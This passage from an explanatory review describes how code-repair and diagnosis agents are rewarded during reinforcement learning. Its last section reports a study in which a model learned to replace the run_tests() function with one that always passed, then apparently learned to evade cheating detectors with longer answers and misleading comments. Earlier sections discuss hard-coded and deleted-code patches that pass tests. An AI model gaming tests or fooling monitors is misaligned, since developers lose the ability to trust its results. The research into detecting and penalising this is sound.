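The agent has to list evidence for its answer, but the evidence earns no reward. An agent that guessed the cause and segment without opening a table would receive the full 1.00. Lucky guesses are much rarer here than with five services, because the agent has to pick among 12 causes and often a segment. Still, the diagnosis is itself the outcome here, and the reward doesn't score the reasoning behind it. The agent also has nothing to repair, so the experiment can't test whether better diagnoses lead to better fixes. It does show that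 a model can learn to diagnose from a reward for the right cause, provided that a program can check its answer against the true cause.

### Ranking repairs with the same test result

Wu and colleagues studied software repair, where tests determine most of the reward. Their agent makes eight attempts at each repair, and the same model then acts as the judge. It compares two attempts at a time, either both passing or both failing, picks the one with better debugging, and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong. The judge sees the agent's actions and their results, but not its private reasoning. It also sees the correct patch, which the agent never sees while it works.

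A statistical model turns these choices into a score s for each attempt, such that

chance that attempt i beats attempt j = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The scores are fitted to the judge's choices, with stronger preferences counting for more. The training program then rescales the scores to values q between −1 and 1. In the main experiments, every success gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0.15 × q, so a failure always gets less than a success, however it is ranked.

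Wu and colleagues calculate an attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other attempts from its own reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. Each of the four attempts at the payment fault would therefore be compared with the average of the other three.

| Attempt | Reward with ranking | Advantage, tests alone | Advantage, with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the ledger leak, repaired it | 1 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
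| Restarted services, blamed notifications | 1 | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| Blamed fraud screening, payments still failed | −0.15 | −0.67 | −0.87 |
| Named the ledger leak, mistyped the repair | +0.15 | −0.67 | −0.47 |

Training now discourages the mistyped repair less than the attack on fraud screening, but it encourages the lucky restart as much as before. The ranking matters more when all the attempts fail, because tests alone then give no signal, while the ranking gives the better failures a positive advantage. The ranking can also exaggerate small differences. If a group contains exactly two failures, one gets +0.15 and the other −0.15, even if the judge only slightly prefers one.

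### A small gain in repairs

In the main comparison, Qwen3 models were trained with and without the ranking, on the same tasks and for the same number of steps. The table shows the average share of problems each trained model solved over three evaluations. SWE-bench-Live Lite is a similar set of 300 software problems.

| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified, tests alone | SWE-bench Verified, with ranking | SWE-bench-Live Lite, tests alone | SWE-bench-Live Lite, with ranking |
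|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% | 7.11% | 8.67% |
| 14 billion parameters, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% | 6.33% | 8.11% |
| 32 billion parameters, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% | 7.67% | 8.56% |

The gains are small but appear in all six comparisons. Their size is uncertain because repeated evaluations of one trained model don't measure how much results vary between training runs. The ranking adds about 20% to the training time. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit, because the 14-billion-parameter model did better after 270 steps with the ranking than after 400 without it.

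To check whether the judge's choices mattered, Wu and colleagues also trained the smaller model with random bonuses of the same size. It solved 30.9% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 31.0% when trained on tests alone and 33.2% when trained with the judge's ranking. The gain therefore did not come merely from varying the rewards.

It doesn't show that the judge rewarded good diagnosis. The judge had the correct patch, so it could have favored attempts that edited the right file, whatever had led the agent there. Its instructions were to ignore superficial resemblance to a known patch, but the researchers didn't test withholding the patch or ranking attempts by resemblance alone. The judge was also far from perfect. Its agreement with another model, Kimi K2.5, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where random choices would score about 0.5.

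The agent's behaviour changed very little. These figures come from 1,500 attempts on SWE-bench Verified with each version of the smaller model.

| Behaviour | Tests alone | With ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Viewed a related file before the first edit | 0.733 | 0.748 |
| Followed a search with an edit to what it found | 0.465 | 0.494 |
| Ran a test after editing | 0.301 | 0.311 |
| Repeated a command | 0.209 | 0.208 |
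| Searches per attempt | 4.74 | 4.06 |
| Errors per attempt | 13.38 | 12.76 |

The rise from 0.733 to 0.748 means that in about 22 more attempts out of 1,500, the model looked at a related file before changing anything. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Most of the shifts are in the hoped-for direction, but they are weak evidence that the model learned to debug differently.

### Why ranking failures helped more than ranking successes

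A developer worried about lucky fixes would want to rank the successes, since the lucky ones are among them. For successes, the judge is instructed to check whether the patch addressed "the root cause rather than only symptom-matching". Wu and colleagues tried ranking the successes with the smaller model at 270 steps.

| Which attempts the judge ranked | Average solved | Solved at least once in three attempts |
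|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Successes | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Successes and failures | 33.1% | 44.6% |
| Failures | 33.2% | 46.6% |

Ranking failures gave most of the benefit, and ranking successes as well brought no further improvement. One likely reason is that the model failed more often than it succeeded, so many groups contained only failures and gave no signal without a ranking. The judge may also be better at recognising a failure that came close than at telling a careful success from a lucky one.

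But the table counts only repairs that pass the tests, so it wouldn't show whether a model had learned to avoid lucky fixes. Such a model might pass no more tests than before. The experiment shows that ranking successes is a poor way to raise the number of passing repairs, but leaves open whether fewer of those repairs are lucky.

The scoring method also mattered. In early trials, results did not clearly improve when the judge checked each attempt separately against a list of criteria, or when it scored the whole group at once.

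### Charging for mistakes in successful attempts

*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does mark down successes. Its agents do household tasks in a text-based simulation (such as heating or cleaning an object), shop online, or search for answers to questions. After each attempt, the policy receives the outcome and reports its own mistakes. For each mistake, it must give a type from a fixed list, the step where it happened and an exact quotation from that step. A program discards any report whose quotation doesn't match.

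The training program sets a price between 0 and 1 for each type of mistake. It compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, and mistakes that go more strongly with failure get a higher price. Mistakes that don't go with failure cost nothing. For the household tasks, where success earns 10 and failure 0, the total penalty for an attempt is

penalty = the smaller of 9 and λ × S

Here S is the sum of the weights of all reported mistakes divided by the number of steps, capped at 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program divides the penalty among the steps with mistakes, in proportion to the weights of those mistakes.

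Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 steps but makes two mistakes, weighted 1 and 0.5. S is then 1.5/20 = 0.075. Early in one training run, λ was 26.5, so the penalty λS is about 2, ignoring some extra weight that the method gives to the first mistake. The step with the larger mistake loses 1.33 and the other loses 0.66, so they score 8.67 and 9.34, while the remaining 18 steps keep the full 10. If other attempts in the group failed, all 20 steps probably still score above the group's average. If every attempt succeeded, the two mistakes probably fall below the average, so training discourages them.

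The penalty never exceeds 9, so every step of a successful attempt scores at least 1 and no step of a failed attempt scores above 0. This guarantee applies when the method compares whole attempts, but not when it compares decisions made in similar situations.

In the shop, a scheme like this could penalise an agent for restarting notifications before it found the ledger leak. This resembles the penalty for wrong fixes, except that the agent reports the mistakes and the training data determine how much each one is penalised. In the household tasks, the method penalised 62% of successful attempts.

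An agent that has to report its own mistakes has an incentive to leave them out. Zhu and colleagues exclude the text of the reports from the reinforcement learning update, so training never directly rewards the model for reporting less. But the agent and the reporter are the same model, so changes in one could still affect the other. In practice, the reports' coverage of mistakes found by a stronger model rose from 66% to 71% during training.

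### Better results on long tasks

The training also added a step before reinforcement learning, in which the policy learned to imitate a stronger model's reports of mistakes. To account for this step, Zhu and colleagues also trained two comparison models from the same starting point, without the penalty. One used GRPO and the other used GiGPO, an earlier method that also compares decisions in similar situations. The table shows success rates for a 4-billion-parameter model.

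| Training | Household tasks | Online purchases | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no practice in reporting mistakes | 49.3% | 55.1% | 39.7% |
| GRPO, after practice | 71.6% | 66.4% | 45.7% |
| GiGPO, after practice | 80.6% | 68.0% | 46.5% |
| Penalty for mistakes, after practice | 91.0% | 71.5% | 43.8% |

On the household tasks, practice alone raised GRPO's result by 22 points. The practice data also included a few examples of successful actions, so some of that gain may not come from learning to find mistakes. The penalty added another 10 points over GiGPO, its closest comparison, or about 14 of the 134 test tasks.

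The advantage shrinks as the tasks get shorter. The household tasks allow 30 steps, the shopping tasks 15 and the search questions only four. On the search questions, the penalised model did worse than both comparison models. The shopping result is harder to interpret because the penalised model, unlike the comparison models, earned partial credit for products that matched some of the request. Locating a mistake plausibly helps on long tasks, because a single reward for the whole attempt gives little information about which of 30 steps went wrong.

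The penalties fell on the important mistakes more often than GiGPO's did. In each of 300 failed attempts, a separate language model marked the earliest step whose correction would probably have led to success. That step received the largest penalty in 82 attempts, up from 21 with GiGPO, but in nearly three quarters of the attempts the largest penalty still fell on a different step.

The agent's behaviour changed more than in the software experiment. By the last ten updates, training attempts took 12 steps on average, compared with about 22 for ordinary GRPO without the practice stage. Part of this difference arose because the agent succeeded more often, and failed attempts usually run to the 30-step limit. But the agent also stopped revisiting searched places sooner than the GRPO model that had the same practice.

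These results come from one training run per method, and Zhu and colleagues warn that several of their comparisons change more than one thing. The diagnosis also differs from software debugging because the agent explains what it did wrong after it knows the outcome, and there is no hidden fault to find. A matching quotation proves that the agent quoted the step accurately, but the step may not have been a mistake. The experiment supports penalizing wasted actions, but provides less evidence about whether an agent would learn to name the cause of a software failure.

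### Scoring each step of an investigation

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) went further and rewarded only the steps. Its system investigates faults in cloud applications and divides the work among several agents. An Observer decides what to examine next, a Probe runs read-only commands, and an Executor makes changes. The researchers trained the Observer, a 14-billion-parameter model that can't run commands itself.

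At each step of a past successful investigation, the Observer proposed four possible next decisions. A language model scored them on five criteria and a fixed rule checked the format:

reward = 0.30 × reasoning + 0.30 × target + 0.15 × summary + 0.10 × type of action + 0.10 × format + 0.05 × confidence

Each score runs from 0 to 1. The target score reflects whether the Observer is looking at the right part of the system. If one decision examines the ledger and has a target score of 1, and an otherwise equal decision examines notifications and has a target score of 0.2, the first gets 0.24 more reward. The formula has no term for solving the whole task.

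The Observer trained on 23 tasks covering 11 types of fault. Of the 63 test tasks, 48 involved 15 types it hadn't trained on. The other 15 tasks involved familiar types, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which produced the training examples, had failed them. The results therefore mostly measure performance on new types of fault.

| Task | Number of tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
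| Detect whether there is a fault | 22 | 65.5% | 90.9% |
| Locate the faulty component | 22 | 22.7% | 18.2% |
| Classify the root cause | 12 | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Repair the fault | 7 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| All | 63 | 33.7% | 42.9% |

Most of the improvement came from detection. The 16.7% figure for root causes is weak evidence of a large gain because it represents only 2 of 12 tasks in a single run. Over five runs, the trained system classified the root cause correctly at least once in 5 of the 12 tasks, compared with 3 before training. Repairs didn't improve, perhaps because the Executor, which carries them out, wasn't trained.

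This experiment changed behaviour the most of the four. The average investigation grew from 1.9 steps to 10.9. Longer investigations helped the Observer identify root causes, which requires enough evidence to tell one class of fault from another. In one task, a service was sending traffic to the wrong port. The untrained system stopped after one or two steps and was wrong in all five runs, while the trained one examined the service's settings and was right in four.

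The extra steps hurt when the system had to name the faulty component. Over five runs, the untrained system found it at least once in 11 of 22 tasks, and the trained one in 7. In one case, the advertising service of an online shop had failed. The untrained system noticed the service's errors after two steps and named it correctly. The trained system saw the same errors but continued for ten steps, found that the failure had also affected the product catalogue, and named the catalogue instead.

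Yang and colleagues attribute this loss of precision to a reward for completing the task, but their formula scores individual decisions. A likelier explanation is that the reward favours sensible next steps, which don't guarantee a correct diagnosis, without teaching the Observer when to stop or how to choose between several anomalies. The confidence score may also reduce precision, because it penalises high confidence at the start of an investigation, even when the first error the Observer sees is the right one.

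### Which comparisons isolate the diagnosis

A researcher has to train the same model twice, changing only the diagnosis score, to find out what that score adds. The four studies differ in how close they come to this design.

| Study | What the added reward or penalty depends on | Comparison | What the comparison can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A completely correct cause and segment | Partial credit for the same diagnosis | The effect of the bonus, but not of scoring a diagnosis alongside a repair |
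| Wu and colleagues | How the agent worked in failed repairs | Tests alone, and random bonuses | The effect of the ranking, but not how much of it comes from the judge's access to the patch |
| Zhu and colleagues | Mistakes in the agent's own actions | The same starting model without penalties | Probably a benefit on long tasks, though other details also differ |
| Yang and colleagues | The quality of each decision | The system before training | The effect of the whole training procedure |

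Only Sun and colleagues score the named cause against the true one, but their study has no repairs to compare the diagnoses with. Wu and colleagues have the clearest test of an extra reward in software repair, but their judge does not assess a stated diagnosis. Yang and colleagues don't include a model trained on outcomes alone, which might have made the same gains.

None of the four studies trains two agents on the same repairs, rewarding one only for passing tests and the other for both passing tests and identifying the correct cause. Such an experiment would have to count correct diagnoses as well as successful repairs, as Clark and colleagues' benchmark of planted faults already does for agents that have finished training.

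## Do penalties stop fixes that avoid the cause?

A developer can also leave the diagnosis unscored and give less reward to repairs that avoid the fault. Suppose the shop's ledger has a function that returns a customer's current balance. It takes the opening balance and a list of later balances, and it should return the opening balance if the list is empty. Instead, it fails:

```python
def current_balance(opening, later):
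    return later[-1]   # last item in the list; an error if there is none
```

The visible test checks that `current_balance(50, [])` returns 50. Three different patches pass it:

```python
# General fix
def current_balance(opening, later):
    if not later:
        return opening
    return later[-1]

# Hard-coded fix
def current_balance(opening, later):
    if not later:
        return 50
    return later[-1]

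# Deletion
def current_balance(opening, later):
    return opening
```

The hard-coded fix gives every new customer a balance of 50, and the deletion leaves out everything that happened after the account opened. Each kind of penalty affects the patches differently.

| Penalty for | General fix | Hard-coded fix | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a test that passed before | No penalty | No penalty | Penalty, if a test uses a list with entries |
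| A large edit | Two added lines | Two added lines | One changed line, so the smallest penalty |
| Behaving differently from a known repair | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty |
| Writing a test's answer into the code | No penalty | Penalty, if a detector notices | No penalty |

None of these penalties depends on the agent's explanation, so an agent that submits the general fix but blames the database for the error is not penalized.

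### Patches that compile without repairing the program

Before a C or C++ program can run, a compiler must translate it into instructions for the computer. If the code calls a function that no longer exists, compilation fails. An agent can correct the call, but it can also delete the call or write an empty function with the missing name. All three patches may compile, but only the first keeps the program's behaviour.

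Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, trained an agent on 1,110 real compilation failures. (Their first author is not the Li of *EnGRICH*.) They had no tests for these programs, but they did have the developers' own repairs, which they cut down to the changes that fixed the error. A language model, Kimi-K2.5, compared each of the agent's patches with this reference and judged whether the two would behave in the same way. The reward was

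- 0 if the program didn't compile
- 0.5 if it compiled but the patch didn't match the reference in behaviour
- 1 if it compiled and the patch matched.

As with flawed successes in *FAPO*, training encourages a patch that merely compiles only until correct repairs outnumber failures.

When Li and colleagues rewarded compilation alone, the compilation rate rose sharply and then fell back, while the rate of correct repairs stagnated or slipped. They conclude that the agent was learning shortcuts. That is plausible, but they didn't count how many of its patches deleted code or bypassed the fault.

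The full method also used a judge's score for each step of an attempt. These scores didn't change the attempt's reward, only how strongly training reinforced or discouraged each step. Suppose an attempt with a positive advantage has two equally long steps that score 0.9 and 0.3. Their average is 0.6, so the steps get weights of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If the attempt's advantage is negative, the weights swap, so training discourages the worse step more.

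Accuracy on 400 new failures rose from 38.5% before training to 53.5% with the full method. To separate the contributions of the method's parts, the researchers took a model partway through training with the three-level reward and continued training it in three ways. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and compilation rates.

| Continued training with | Correct repair | Compiles but doesn't match | Doesn't compile |
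|---|---|---|---|
| Three-level reward | 48.0% | 38.3% | 13.8% |
| 1 for a correct repair, 0 for anything else | 47.5% | 36.8% | 15.8% |
| Three-level reward and step scores | 53.0% | 36.8% | 10.3% |

The three-level reward raised the repair rate from 38.5% to 48.0%, and the step scores added another 5 points, or 20 more repairs out of 400. The agent also finished in 17 steps on average instead of 23.5. Partial credit for compiling made a difference of only two repairs. But the run without partial credit started from a model that had already trained with it, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a model trained without it from the start.

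Over a third of the patches still compiled but didn't match the reference, and the step scores reduced that share by only 1.5 points. More of the improvement came from having fewer failed compilations. Some of the remaining mismatches are honest mistakes, so we can't tell from these figures how common evasive patches were. All of these runs excluded attempts spoiled by technical faults, such as a compiler running out of time. The researchers didn't measure how much excluding them helped, because training often collapsed in early runs when they left out any part of that procedure.

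The judge also accepted some evasive patches. People checked 400 patches that compiled, half of which the judge had accepted. They rejected 24 of the 200 accepted patches, including 11 that suppressed the error without fixing its cause and 6 that used crude workarounds, such as switching off a warning. Wrong acceptances were about as common among the full method's patches (5 out of 50) as among those from the three-level reward alone (6 out of 50), so these small samples show no sign that the agent had learned to fool the judge.

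### No reward for breaking a passing test

A developer with tests can refuse to reward a fix that breaks any of them. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, use this rule in their system, *FixAudit*. They train one model for two roles. The Fixer repairs a program that fails a test, and the Auditor reads the repaired program and writes a new test to expose any remaining fault.

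In the first round, a fix earns 1 if it passes the failing test and every test that the original program passed, and 0 otherwise. Some tests are hidden, so the model can't tailor its code to them. If any test uses a list with entries, the deletion in the balance function earns 0. The hard-coded fix still earns 1, because the original program failed on every empty list and so had no correct behaviour there to break.

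The second round makes the hard-coded fix less rewarding. The Auditor might test an opening balance of 80 with an empty list, which shows that the program wrongly returns 50. The Fixer then tries again, and its reward is

reward = the smaller of 1 and 0.1 × (newly passed hidden tests), plus 1 if all hidden tests pass

A fix that breaks a passing test still earns 0. A fix that passes three more hidden tests earns 0.3 if other tests still fail, and 1.3 if no other tests fail.

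Tang and colleagues tested the system on four sets of competition problems and removed parts of it in turn.

| Version | Average share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 34.7% |
| Fixer must pass the Auditor's test | 31.1% |
| Auditor can't read the program | 30.0% |
| First-round Fixer only | 26.3% |

The new tests helped, especially when the Auditor could read the code. Requiring the Fixer to pass them made results worse, probably because many of the tests were wrong. On the two problem sets where the researchers could check, 24% and 29% of the Auditor's tests had the wrong expected answer. But no version dropped the rule about broken tests, so the experiment doesn't show how much that rule contributed.

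### Charging for large edits

A model rewarded only for passing tests may rewrite much of a program to repair one line. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with an *edit cost*, which is the number of lines inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of lines in the faulty program. During training on correctness alone, the edit cost rose above 0.6.

Their method, *EA-GRPO*, penalises large edits only when the model already repairs a program reliably. A failed attempt earns 0. A successful one earns

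reward = 1 − β × P

if the share of successful attempts in its group is at least α, and 1 otherwise. P compares the attempt's edit cost with those of the other successes in the group. It lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for larger edits. In the main experiments α was 0.8 and β was 0.05, so the penalty could never exceed 0.05, and every success beat every failure.

But even a small penalty can matter. If a group contains only the three patches to the balance function and all of them pass, the deletion earns a reward of about 0.99 and the other two earn about 0.97. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the deletion gets an advantage of about +1.4 and each of the others gets about −0.7. If the visible test is the only check, *EA-GRPO* would therefore teach the model to delete the lookup.

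Ke and colleagues trained with much more thorough tests, and the penalty worked well. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. A repair counts as precise if it passes every test and its edit is no larger than the reference repair's.

| Language | Training | Correct repairs | Precise repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | None | 86.3% | 60.7% |
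| Python | Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% |
| Python | Correctness and edit penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% |
| Verilog | None | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Verilog | Correctness only | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Verilog | Correctness and edit penalty | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Rewarding correctness alone made the repairs less precise in both languages, and the edit penalty reversed this without reducing correctness. A 3-billion-parameter model gave a similar result, although its correctness in Python was 1.5 points lower with the penalty. Simply asking the 7-billion-parameter model to make minimal changes helped much less, raising precise repairs in Python from 60.7% to 66.5%.

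The researchers also varied the threshold α and the strength β for the same model in Python.

| Threshold α | Strength β | Correct repairs | Precise repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 90.7% | 81.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 91.2% | 81.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 85.1% | 80.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 88.8% | 77.9% |
| No penalty | – | 89.8% | 47.4% |

At a strength of 0.05, delaying the penalty until the model was accurate changed the number of correct repairs by less than one out of 164 test problems. A stronger penalty did more harm, so the results support using a weak penalty more clearly than delaying it.

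### Dividing the reward among edited lines

A large patch may contain one line that repairs the fault and many that don't matter. *BOOSTAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to predict the quality of a whole patch and another to divide that score among the edited passages. The first model's training target combines test results with a capped penalty for large edits. If the second model rates two passages 1 and 0, they receive about 88% and 12% of the reward.

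The table shows the share of problems solved by a 32-billion-parameter model. Defects4J is a set of bugs in Java programs, while all the training programs were in Python.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 11.3% |
| Imitation of working repairs | 23.4% | 14.9% |
| Imitation, then reward for the whole patch | 38.3% | 19.2% |
| Imitation, then reward divided among edits | 40.7% | 24.8% |

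Dividing the reward added 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 5.6 on Defects4J. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was consistent across three training runs, with averages of 38.3 ± 0.3% without the divided reward and 40.7 ± 0.5% with it. The researchers didn't test the edit penalty separately, so its effect is unknown.

These gains are also weak evidence about evasive fixes. When a patch passes the tests, *BOOSTAPR* labels every edited passage as good. If the hard-coded balance passed, `return 50` would become an example of a good line. When a patch fails, the labels come mostly from the error report, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed. In a check of 50 such labels, people agreed with 82%, but they agreed with only 64% of those based on a rougher rule. The model that scores whole patches doesn't receive a description of the fault either. Adding one lowered the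 share of problems solved, perhaps because the model learned to recognize easy faults instead of good patches.

### Is a small edit evidence of a right diagnosis?

Unless an agent knows which line is wrong, it may have to rewrite all the code instead of correcting that line. In one of Ke and colleagues' examples, a function should round 14.5 up to 15 and −14.5 down to −15, but it does the reverse. The model trained on correctness alone rewrote the whole function and still got negative numbers wrong, while the model trained with the edit penalty corrected only the two faulty lines.

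That is some evidence that the model had located the fault. But in this training, a language model had inserted the faults into working programs, so a small repair was usually available. The researchers also didn't ask the trained model to name the cause. The model may have learned to find faults, or just to copy most of the original program and change whatever looked odd.

Even a one-character fix can leave part of the cause in place. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a program is given a target and a list of excluded numbers. It has to find the integer closest to the target that isn't on the list, choosing the smaller one in a tie. The answer may be zero or negative, but a partly repaired program accepts only numbers greater than 0. It passes every public test and 13 of 15 hidden ones. For a target of 1 with 1 excluded, it returns 2 instead of 0. The Fixer changes "greater than" to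 "greater than or equal to", and all 15 hidden tests pass, although the program still rejects negative answers.

Yet the program still rejects negative numbers. If the target is 1 and the list excludes 0, 1 and 2, the right answer is −1, but the program returns 3. The hidden tests evidently contain no such case, so the smallest change that passed them fixed the example but kept most of the mistaken assumption.

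Some true repairs are also large. In the compilation failures that Li, Su and colleagues collected, the median repair changed three lines, but the largest changed 378, even after the researchers had removed unrelated changes. Nearly half of the repairs were in files that the compiler's error message didn't point to, so the shortest way to silence an error may be in the wrong file. In the payment system, the ledger might open connections in 40 places and never close them. A true repair would change all 40 places, while a scheduled restart might take one line.

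*EA-GRPO* partly allows for this because it compares only successful attempts at the same problem. If every successful repair has to change 40 places, none of them is penalized much. But if the restart also passes the tests, it gets the higher reward. A small edit is therefore useful evidence only when the tests reject the shortcuts.

### Penalties and filters for cheating on tests

A developer can also use a detector to find attempts that cheat and penalise them directly. In late 2025, researchers compared ways of doing this while training Qwen3-4B to solve programming problems. A function called `run_tests()`, named in the problem statement, checked each solution. As if by mistake, the system let the model's own code replace that function with one that always passed.

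Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. During ordinary GRPO training, it learned to use the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. By the end, it cheated on 79% of new problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the function anyway.

The researchers tried two ways of handling an answer that a detector had flagged. A *penalty* took away as much reward as a correct solution earned. *Screening* left the answer out of the training update. They paired each method with several detectors and ran the training three times for each pairing.

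With a detector that was always right, the penalty kept cheating at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Both versions solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, which the researchers couldn't explain. Screening worked slightly less well because it gave the model no reason to avoid cheating. Correct answers that also replaced the test function stayed in the training data, and the model replaced the function more often.

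Imperfect detectors gave less predictable results:

- The researchers made the perfect detector wrong 10% of the time. With the penalty, one of the three runs learned to cheat, and the average rate of cheating was 15%.
- A classifier that read the model's internal activity was right only about 80% of the time during training. With the penalty, it still prevented cheating in all three runs. With screening, one run learned to cheat.
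- A language model judge was right about half the time, but it caught roughly 85–95% of the cheating. The penalty still gave protection, while two of the three screening runs learned to cheat.

Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine whether a detector works. The judge flagged many honest answers but missed few dishonest ones. This protected the tests, but models trained with less accurate detectors solved fewer problems. At the same detector accuracy, this loss was about 2.3 points smaller with screening than with the penalty. Most runs ended with either almost no cheating or a cheating rate of 40–60%, so a developer who trained only once could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

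The run that failed with the 90% detector shows how large a penalty has to be. A correct solution earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned 0.5. An undetected cheat therefore earned 3.5, and a detected one lost 3 and kept 0.5. Its average reward was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest but wrong answer earned only 0.5, so cheating still earned more than failing honestly. If the detector catches a share q of the cheating, the penalty must exceed 3/q to reverse this, or about 3.33 at q = 0.9. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 would lower the average reward for cheating to −0.1, but it would also take more from solutions wrongly flagged as cheating.

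Screening can also fail when the detector misses only a few cheats. In one run, it discarded more than half of the attempts, so the missed cheats made up a large part of what remained. The model then learned from them within a few steps.

Some runs also showed signs that the model was learning to avoid detection. In runs that ended in cheating, the detectors' accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to end. One model began to write much longer answers, which the language model judge was worse at checking. In another run, the cheating answers that escaped detection contained more comments, including some that misdescribed the code. The researchers had too few runs to tell whether training had favoured these changes because they fooled the detector. If it had, penalising bad fixes would have made the model's explanations less accurate.
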